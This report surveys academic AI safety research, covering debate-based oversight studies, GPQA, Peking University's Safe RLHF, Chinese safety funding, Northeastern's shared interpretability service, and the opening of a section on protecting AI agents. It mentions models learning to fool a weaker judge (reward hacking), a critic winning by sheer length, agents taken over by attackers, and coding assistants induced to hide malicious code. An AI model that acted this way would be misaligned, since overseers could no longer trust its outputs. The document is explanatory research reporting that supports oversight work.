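The debaters' only built-in advantage over the judges was that they could read the story. A judge can understand a quoted line from a story immediately, but a quotation from a chemistry paper may not help someone who has never studied chemistry. The judges also had no stake in the answers. In 91% of the debates they started out between 45% and 55% sure, and people are rarely that undecided on a question about vaccines or immigration.

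### What later debate studies found

Akbir Khan and colleagues, including Bowman, used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They again hid the text from the judges, who included 30 people and AI models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open-weight model to win debates before an AI judge. This training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a model to win as a consultant made no clear difference. They also varied what the judge could see.

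| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Judges scored 9 points higher with debate than with a single consultant, and 7 of those points came from seeing arguments for both answers. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most 2. Judges did just as well with one-round debates, in which neither side could reply. These results fit poorly with the original theory, which relied on debaters exposing each other's lies.

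Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone, except when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The NYU finding that debate beat consultancy is therefore only modest evidence for debate.

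The mixed results may depend on how the critic compares with the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another criticise the answer, while a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, since a critic that is no better than the judge at spotting errors can add little.

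Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who already had opinions. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose about half of them for holding a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing between two answers, while consultancy didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

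Weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

Irving and his co-authors proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of these studies tested it only on models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers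 rewarded it using the real answers.

This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training, though the gain in peak accuracy is small. The judge favoured long criticisms, so in early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers then limited it to 150 words, which also stopped it from explaining some points properly.

### GPQA, a test that people could not look up

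In the 2023 debates, the judge knew less than the debaters only because the researchers had hidden the story. David Rein, Julian Michael, Bowman and others wrote GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice science questions that are hard for people outside the field even when nothing is hidden. The questions had to be hard to look up because a judge who can find the answer online doesn't need help from a debate.

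To check this, the team gave the questions to experts in the relevant field and to skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely. The experts got 65% right, or 74% if their clear mistakes are left out, according to the benchmark catalogue labindex. The non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most people now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed most and the non-experts did worst. Experts score 81.3% on it. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an independent ranking, GPT-3.5 scores 31%, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 50%, and GPT-5 scores 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%.

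Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the best ones score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The leading model misses only about nine questions. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of the questions, or 16, may be invalid, so some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own figures for models from 2023 to 2025 were close to its independent results, so exaggeration by companies does not explain the high scores.

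### What a saturated test still offers

GPQA may be more useful now for oversight experiments with human judges than when it was new. When models got most of the questions wrong, a judge might reject the right answer because the model defending it was weak in the subject. A model that can answer nearly all the questions can defend the right answer competently or deliberately defend a wrong one. Researchers can then use the answer key to check whether a historian judging a chemistry debate recognizes the wrong answer. They would have to keep judges from using chatbots, which can now easily answer questions that were too hard to look up with a search engine.

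The test is less useful with AI judges. A strong recent model can answer most of the questions alone, so the debate adds little, and researchers would have to use an older or smaller judge. Elasky and colleagues searched for suitable benchmarks and found that most were saturated or had unreliable answers. They chose programming problems and visual logic puzzles that their models still often failed.

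GPQA is least useful for training experiments, since a model that scores 95% before training has almost nothing left to learn from better oversight. Kenton and colleagues made a similar criticism of another team's 2026 debate training, which used maths problems that the model had nearly mastered. They thought this was why the team had limited how long the model could reason, which made the model artificially worse. They chose harder problems for their own experiment.

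### The group without its founder

By his own account, Bowman led the group from 2022 to 2024. He was on leave the whole time. NYU still named him as a leader in July 2026, but He He and Mengye Ren have probably been running the group since 2024.

The group still studies oversight. He He studies how to verify models' answers on complicated real-world tasks and how to monitor models for unintended behaviour, and has advertised for one or two new doctoral students. But much of the work on debate has moved elsewhere. Of the teams behind the 2026 studies, Kenton's is at Google DeepMind, Carro's is mostly at Argentine universities, and two of the three people on Elasky's are at Palaestra Research.

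Three doctoral students whom He He supervised or co-supervised graduated in 2024 and joined AI companies: Yanda Chen went to Anthropic, Richard Pang to Meta and Trieu Trinh to Google DeepMind. Three postdocs who left in 2023 or 2024 became assistant professors, including Shi Feng, whom Bowman co-supervised and who is now at George Washington University. Not all six of these researchers worked on alignment.

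The group also still attracts a small amount of funding. He and Ren received a $25,000 gift from Microsoft in July 2026, which they can spend on whatever their language-model research needs, such as paying people to judge debates.

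## Peking University's alignment team and Chinese universities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings. Raters often have to weigh how useful an answer is against the harm it could do. In 2023 a team at Peking University in Beijing introduced a variant called Safe RLHF. The team had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

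### The team and its backers

The team's leader, Yaodong Yang, is an assistant professor at the university's Institute for AI. He studied in China and then at Imperial College London, and Peking University's *Yaodong Yang* also lists a visiting post at King's College London. He specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. He runs the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab, according to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a speaker profile from a conference in Singapore.

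The Safe RLHF paper has eight authors, all at Peking University. One of the four lead authors, the doctoral student Ji, is also a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where he has a second adviser. The PKU-Alignment team also maintains free software, including OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium, which other researchers can use to develop and compare safe reinforcement learning methods.

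Like Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Yang studies AI safety while holding a post at an organisation that develops AI. *Yaodong Yang*, a Berggruen Institute profile from his 2024–25 fellowship there, lists him as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that trains its own models. He has also led alignment work on Baichuan2, from a Chinese start-up, and on models from Pengcheng and Hong Kong.

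Some of his support comes from the state. Peking University lists a national programme for young talent, a scheme for researchers returning from abroad and an award from the China Association for Science and Technology. The university also has an LLM Safety Alignment Center in Shanghai that draws on his team's research. It isn't clear how much of the group's budget comes from the government and how much from companies.

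### Two questions instead of one

In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house. Step-by-step instructions would be more helpful but less safe than a refusal. A rater who must pick the better answer has to decide how much the harm matters, and raters may disagree.

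Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the task into four steps:

1. Raters mark each answer as safe or unsafe. It counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violations and financial crime.
2. They rank answers to the same question by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, while a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
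4. The chatbot learns to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

The reward model gives each answer a number *R*. The probability that a rater finds answer A more helpful than answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*A − *R*B)), so an answer that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. The cost model uses the same formula for harm, with higher numbers for more harmful answers.

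Rankings alone don't determine the score at which harm begins, because adding 100 to every score would leave all the differences the same. The cost model therefore also learns from the safety labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the researchers a fixed point from which to set a limit.

The list of categories determines what the chatbot treats as harmful. One of the 14 is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which the guidelines describe as discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies. Taken literally, this would classify a fair summary of an election debate as unsafe. The method would work just as well with a different list, so it can suppress political argument as effectively as bomb-making instructions.

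### How the limit works

The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible while the average cost *C* stays at or below a limit *t*. The researchers turn this into a single score, *R* − *λC*, where *λ*, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on harm. After each adjustment of the chatbot, they update the price:

ln *λ*(new) = ln *λ*(old) + *α* × *λ*(old) × (average *C* − *t*)

If the average cost is above the limit, the last bracket is positive and *λ* rises. If it is below the limit, *λ* falls. The constant *α* sets the speed. In the third round of training, Dai and colleagues started with *λ* at 1, *α* at 0.04 and the limit at −3. The average costs in this example are invented:

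| Update | Average cost | Distance above the limit | Old *λ* | New *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | 1.30 | 1.23 |

In the first update, ln *λ* goes from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so *λ* becomes e^0.08, or 1.08.

Suppose the instructions for breaking into the house have a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 2, while a polite refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. With *λ* at 1, the instructions score 3.5 and the refusal 3, so training favours the instructions. Raising *λ* to 1.30 changes the scores to 2.9 and 3.3, so training favours the refusal. Once the chatbot is well within the limit, *λ* falls again so that the chatbot doesn't learn to refuse everything.

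The weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, which meets the limit even though the tenth answer is badly harmful. Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every answer, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

Later researchers have tried to fix this and other problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes a method that should meet it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training, with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between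 helpfulness and harmlessness while the model is writing, without changing its parameters. It also describes a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which more directly addresses the problem that a model can meet an average limit and still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

### The data and the results

The team hired raters through a Chinese data firm. About 200 people applied, and 70 passed a test by matching at least 90% of the researchers' answers. They earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times the local average. The researchers checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. The harm categories and the idea of separate rankings came from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset by the same team.

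The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers had made from Meta's LLaMA. It suited the experiment because it gave harmful answers about half the time. The team ran the whole procedure three times. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest version with their own questions and added the successful ones to the training data.

Human raters flagged 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final version's. The team also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

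| Gain over the original model | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons.

To compare Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF, the team asked raters for one overall preference on the answers from the first round. Raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% when they ranked helpfulness alone and 66.53% for safety. Training on the single preference made the chatbot more helpful, but it reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. The team also tried seven fixed values of *λ*, from 0.01 to 100. At the extremes, the chatbot did well on one goal but poorly on the other, and even the best values, 1 and 2, did worse than letting *λ* change.

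These results support separating the two questions, though the improvement in agreement is modest and raters still disagreed about a third of the time. The comparison with ordinary RLHF also covers only one round and uses GPT-4 as the judge.

The 2.45% figure is harder to generalise. The team wrote many of the test questions itself and took others from its own attacks on the model. As the Go experiments showed, a defence can work well against familiar attacks and fail against new ones. The chatbot also learned only from single questions, so the results are weak evidence of how it would respond to a user who works towards a harmful answer over a long conversation. The cost model's accuracy in sorting answers into safe and unsafe also fell from 95.62% in the first round to 85.88% in the third, perhaps because the team's attacks had added harder cases.

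### Work in 2025 and 2026

One of the team's more important later papers gives reason to doubt that safety training lasts. Its abstract, on the conference archive's page *Yaodong Yang*, describes language models as elastic. When researchers train an aligned model further, its performance drops quickly as it moves back towards what it learned in pre-training, the initial stage in which it reads huge amounts of text, and then declines more slowly. The effect is stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training data.

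Elasticity is a problem for Safe RLHF, which is a fairly light layer of training on top of a finished model. It is a bigger problem for open-weight models. Anyone can download their parameters and train them further, so a company that releases a well-behaved model can't control what happens to it afterward.

At the same conference in 2025, the team presented PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences on helpfulness and harm. Its authors include Yang and Guo, Ji's adviser in Hong Kong. PKU-Alignment Group also reports four papers at NeurIPS 2025, including two spotlights.

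In 2026 Yang, Ji and others studied whose values a model should follow. In their abstract, on a newer version of the archive's page *Yaodong Yang*, they argue that language models lean towards the values of rich Western democracies. They propose a negotiation between value systems that draws on game theory, Yang's other field. Their complaint is reasonable for models trained mostly on Western text, but someone has to decide who represents each culture before they can negotiate a consensus.

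### Other Chinese groups

The most detailed surveys of the field in China come from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In 2024 it identified 11 key safety research groups with high confidence, most of them in universities. The number is probably higher now, given how quickly Chinese output has grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the survey in July 2026, along with an interactive website.

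The largest single contributor to Chinese research on frontier safety may be Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute rather than a university. It accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database of that research, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. It has a safety programme, but it also builds the InternLM family of models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes China's national AI safety standards, so the laboratory can bring its research into official rules unusually directly. With Concordia, it has also published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

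Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua University tests chatbots for unsafe behaviour. Dai and colleagues took most of their questions for the first round of Safe RLHF from the datasets in two earlier papers, one of them a 2023 safety assessment of Chinese language models that Huang co-wrote.

Peking and Tsinghua are founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. But it is a network of existing institutions, and according to ChinaTalk it began with no budget or staff of its own. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that it was a formal government office, although every member is subject to state supervision. Membership therefore gives a university group a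 voice in international meetings, but probably little money.

### The state and the missing foundations

Public agencies funded robustness research in both China and the United States, but a professor in Beijing has no obvious alternative when the state isn't interested. Russell, by contrast, could open his centre at Berkeley with a foundation's money while he was still waiting for a government decision.

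ChinaTalk blames the structure of Chinese philanthropy more than any lack of concern about AI. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and 77% of the Chinese money came from companies. Donors mostly choose established causes such as health and education. Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, so an independent foundation with unusual priorities is hard to imagine.

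Foreign foundations can't easily fill the gap. Since the Overseas NGO Law of 2016, foreign non-profits have had to register an office in China or work through an approved partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits that once got 80–90% of their money from abroad now get about that share at home. Some Western support still gets through, such as Yang's fellowship from the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, but a fellowship for one professor provides far less than a centre needs.

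The shortage probably hurts independent organisations more than universities, which at least have paid staff and students, but it still affects what a university group can do. A young researcher in Berkeley who wants to spend three years on an odd idea can try a non-profit if no professor will take them on. ChinaTalk argues that in China the realistic choices are an underfunded doctorate or one of a handful of jobs, and that state-backed institutions favour people with established credentials.

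The government has also become more involved in deciding which projects go ahead. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, ten Chinese institutions led by the industry ministry issued final rules in April 2026 that require universities and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects. The committees could catch dangerous experiments but could also make professors avoid awkward subjects, and it's too early to know which effect will be larger.

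### Open models on both sides

Universities can study strong Chinese open-weight models without a company's permission. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* estimates that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are based on Chinese models. Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Days later, Alibaba said its Qwen-3.8 model would be open, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. Its predecessor, Qwen-3.7, had been closed, so researchers can't count on every new version being open.

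This is less of an advantage for Chinese universities than it seems, because anyone abroad can download the same files. Safe RLHF began with an American model in 2023, and American researchers now use Chinese ones. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, describes a study in which researchers at a Berkeley fellowship programme tried to extract information about politically censored subjects from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Researchers who study deception usually have to train a model to lie first, but these models already withheld information they had. A team in Beijing could run the same experiment, but it would probably find the results much harder to publish.

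## Northeastern University's shared access to large models

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1, but running the largest ones takes more computing power than most university groups have. David Bau, an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston, directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open models running on shared machines. Researchers elsewhere can use it free of charge to read and change what happens inside these models. More computing power doesn't give researchers this kind of access to companies' closed models, because the parameters are secret.

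### How much memory a model needs

To run a model, a computer has to hold its parameters in memory, usually at two bytes each. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes (GB). The graphics processors (GPUs) that AI researchers use often have 80 GB each, so storing the parameters alone takes at least eleven GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | 80 GB GPUs needed |
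|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 17 |

Eleven GPUs would cost $275,000 at an assumed $25,000 each, while the hypothetical small group has a computing budget of $25,000 a year. A server usually holds eight GPUs, so the researcher would also have to split the model across two servers. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the memory needed but makes the numbers less precise. DeepSeek released most of R1's parameters in one-byte form.

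### What researchers can afford

Training a model takes far more computing than running one. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics about their hardware and measured how fast it could train various models. They found that four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, in 18 days (72 GPU-days), while its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days (192 GPU-days). This was better than academics commonly assumed, but Pythia-1B is far smaller than the largest Llama model.

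Much interpretability research needs no training, so it can be cheap. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can detect concepts that researchers have inserted into their internal states. The whole project took about 600 GPU-hours on models of up to 72 billion parameters, which would cost about $1,800 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. About a fifth of that time went to the experiments in the paper, and the rest went to preliminary work and discarded runs.

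*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used three GPUs to run its larger models and stored about 3 terabytes of data, mostly the models' internal values. Its local runs took several weeks to months, mainly because saving those values slowed the models down.

A group with modest funds can study models of about 70 billion parameters, but many researchers choose much smaller ones. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were already available, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that engineering and equipment were part of the reason researchers used weaker ones.

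### How an experiment runs

Researchers write experiments for NDIF with NNsight, a free software library. In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, they give Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and change three neurons, which are individual numbers that the model calculates on the way to its answer. The change can make the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". Running this on NDIF takes six steps:

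1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that name the part of the model (three neurons in layer 16), the value to put there (10) and the result she wants back.
2. NNsight doesn't run these lines yet. It turns them into an intervention graph, which describes each operation and where it belongs in the model.
3. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF as text.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that already hold the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each gets the whole graph but handles only its own share of the parameters.
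5. The model processes the words up to layer 16, the server sets the three neurons to 10, and the model continues from there.
6. The server returns only the values she asked for, and her program carries on as if it had calculated them itself.

One setting determines whether the experiment runs on NDIF or on the researcher's own machine, so researchers can try an idea on a small model locally and then run nearly the same code on a large one through NDIF.

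Mathematically, the model is a graph of values and operations, and the experiment is a smaller graph attached to it. Links called getters carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and setters carry the results back. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment can use values from layer 10 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

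The added operations last for a single run and don't change the model's parameters, so many people can share one copy. Sharing uses the GPUs efficiently because an experiment may take less than a second, and a researcher with her own copy would leave it idle while planning the next one. Anthropic's internal tool for similar experiments, Garçon, lets researchers run any code on the model. This makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

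NDIF also avoids moving large amounts of data. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. At 2 bytes per number, saving them all for a 1,000-token text takes about 4.1 GB. But researchers often want only one number, such as how much a change raised the probability of the right answer, and the server can calculate that number and send only that.

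In the NDIF team's own tests, NDIF was much faster than Petals, which spreads a model over many people's computers and has to send internal values to the researcher and back. NDIF was also faster than running the model on a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. With smaller models, the time spent communicating with the server outweighed the gain.

### The award, the machines and the users

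The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides most of NDIF's money and announced a $9 million award in May 2024. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal record, the award runs until the end of April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025. The remaining $2.8 million was not yet certain.

NDIF lists Bau, four other professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. The engineers do the same kind of maintenance that Berkeley's centre hired engineers to do.

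NDIF's computers are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. A June 2026 copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four smaller GPUs each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the largest server has 1,128 GB. It can hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter or DeepSeek R1 at one byte, but not both at once. The page marks the 8B and 70B versions of Llama as "hot" and the two larger models as "warm", which probably means users have to wait for NDIF to load them.

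In autumn 2025, NDIF recruited researchers to test a feature for loading other models on request (NDIF, 2025). NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now advertises the feature, which can also load checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, but this count doesn't show how much researchers depend on the shared machines. NNsight also runs on researchers' own computers, so some of those papers may not have needed the shared service.

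The NSF-funded computers are open only to researchers and educators with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. But the server software is public, so people elsewhere can build their own version. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe one they set up at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany as part of a master's programme. Sixteen researchers from seven European countries tried it for about six weeks in 2025. Requests rose to more than 700 in one day, and users rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, despite slow downloads and occasional freezes.

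The German server had eight 48 GB GPUs, or 384 GB in total, which is too little for Llama 3.1 405B even at one byte per parameter. Different models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 small took up a whole one despite needing well under 1 GB. Participants had free access to a model with 70 billion parameters, but GPT-2 small was still one of the three main models they used. Cost is therefore probably not the only reason researchers study small models.

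### How a model keeps track of beliefs

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used NDIF to study how language models work out what the characters in a story believe. They wrote simple stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If someone asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee".

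The team then ran the model on a second story with different drinks and the people in the opposite order. Carla came first, and the right answer was tea. They copied the model's internal values at the last token from the second story's run into the first story's run, one layer at a time.

In Llama 3 70B, copying the values of a layer after layer 56 from the second story into the first changed the answer to tea in all 80 cases, so the model had already retrieved the drink by then. Copying a layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which was wrong for both stories. The copied values evidently meant something like "the first drink", which was tea in the second story and beer in the first. The model retrieved the drink itself only between layers 52 and 56.

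This result is useful for alignment because similar methods might help detect deception, which can be impossible to recognise from a model's answers alone. But the stories are very simple, and a model can keep track of a character's beliefs without deceiving anyone.

Prakash and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B on two GPUs of their own, so their main findings didn't depend on NDIF. They used the shared service for experiments on Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly six times as large, which they stored at one byte per parameter. Bau and two of his co-authors on this study also worked on the NDIF paper, so the study is better evidence that the service works than that outsiders rely on it.

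### Access to closed models

NDIF can't offer models such as GPT or Claude because their developers keep the parameters secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think a company could run similar software on its own servers and let outsiders request internal values without giving them a copy of the model. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) made a similar proposal. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, a later submission to the US government, Bau complained that American companies were holding back interpretability by blocking access. He also asked for sustained funding for projects such as NDIF, so he had a direct interest in the outcome.

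Companies have reasons to refuse access to a model's internal values. The values could show competitors how the model works, and competitors might use them to train an imitation. A company could limit what leaves its servers and admit only researchers it had vetted, but it would still be paying to help outsiders find faults in its product.

Existing company programmes offer much less. OpenAI and Anthropic give selected researchers free credits to use their models, and NYU's debate researchers had free access to OpenAI's. The credits save money, but researchers usually see only the model's output, as paying customers do. This is enough to study how people judge a debate, but not to repeat the experiment with the drinks.

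Terms of use for closed models often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, and a company may suspend the account of a researcher who keeps trying. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which companies would promise not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith research. This would help a group like Kolter's, which looks for prompts that defeat safeguards, more than it would help Bau's, because it wouldn't give researchers access to the model's internals.

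### The public computing pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that began as a pilot in 2024, addresses the shortage of computing more broadly by giving researchers access to computers, data and models. NSF leads it with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

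Some of these teams work on robustness. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to test whether an attacker could get AI coding assistants to insert hidden malicious code into normal-looking output, and found that the risk was real. Other teams work on crop pests and cancer treatment, so alignment and robustness groups have to share the resource with researchers in other fields.

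NAIRR also supports NDIF, which offers a different service. A team that gets time on an ordinary research computer has to load and manage the model itself, while NDIF's users get access to a model that is already running. NSF now plans to make the NAIRR pilot a permanent programme with a "lean" structure.

Other public services also run large models. Argonne National Laboratory opened one in May 2026 to help scientists analyse data and test ideas (Collins, 2026, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*). It seems meant for people who want to use a model in their work, whereas NDIF is for people who want to examine one.

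### Whether open models are enough

When interpretability research uses open models rather than closed ones, other researchers can often check the results. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers think. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that in his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, nearly 90% of what he calls neuron poles each had one main function. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had judged only about 2% of neurons readable.

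Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single job was too loose. University groups can examine the disputed neurons themselves because Cammarata used an open model, Qwen3-32B, which fits on one 80 GB GPU.

The main argument against relying on open models is that closed ones are more capable, and some behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That lag would matter little for most interpretability research, which takes longer than three months.

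In practice, university researchers may be further behind. The newest model featured on NDIF's home page in June 2026 was DeepSeek R1, from January 2025. Jetstream, another research computing service, dropped R1 in May and added Qwen3.8-27B in August, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. NDIF's users can request newer models, but a model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, nearly twice the memory of NDIF's largest server.

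Even if open models became as capable as closed ones, studying them couldn't settle questions about a particular closed model, which may have different training and extra safeguards. If a company's model deceives its testers, research on Llama could suggest where to look for the cause, but the company would still have to examine its own model or give someone else access to it.

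## ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind on protecting AI agents

University researchers can study some safety problems without access to a model's internals. One is how to stop attackers from taking control of an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as an e-mail account or a web browser. In 2024, Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich published AgentDojo, now a widely used test of how well agents resist such attacks. In 2025, two members of the group and researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a defence that limits what an agent can do even when an attacker has fooled a model.

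### A security group that works on AI

Tramèr is an assistant professor who came to AI from computer security. He wrote his doctorate at Stanford on security and privacy in machine learning, then spent a year at Google Brain. His group, the SPY Lab (for Secure and Private AI), often designs attacks to find out how badly a system can fail.

An undated copy of Tramèr's CV lists nine researchers in his group, including one postdoc, and records Javier Rando's move to Anthropic. At that size, it is an ordinary research group, much smaller than Berkeley's centre.

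The group has public and private funders. The Swiss National Science Foundation supported Jie Zhang, one of AgentDojo's two lead authors, and the research arm of Switzerland's defence procurement office supported the other, Edoardo Debenedetti. Schmidt Sciences' page *Florian Tramèr* lists research awards from Google and Amazon and its own grant for work on protecting agents. Tramèr also co-founded a start-up, Invariant Labs, and mentors at the fellowship programme MATS, according to MATS's page *Florian Tramèr*.

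### Why an agent may obey a stranger

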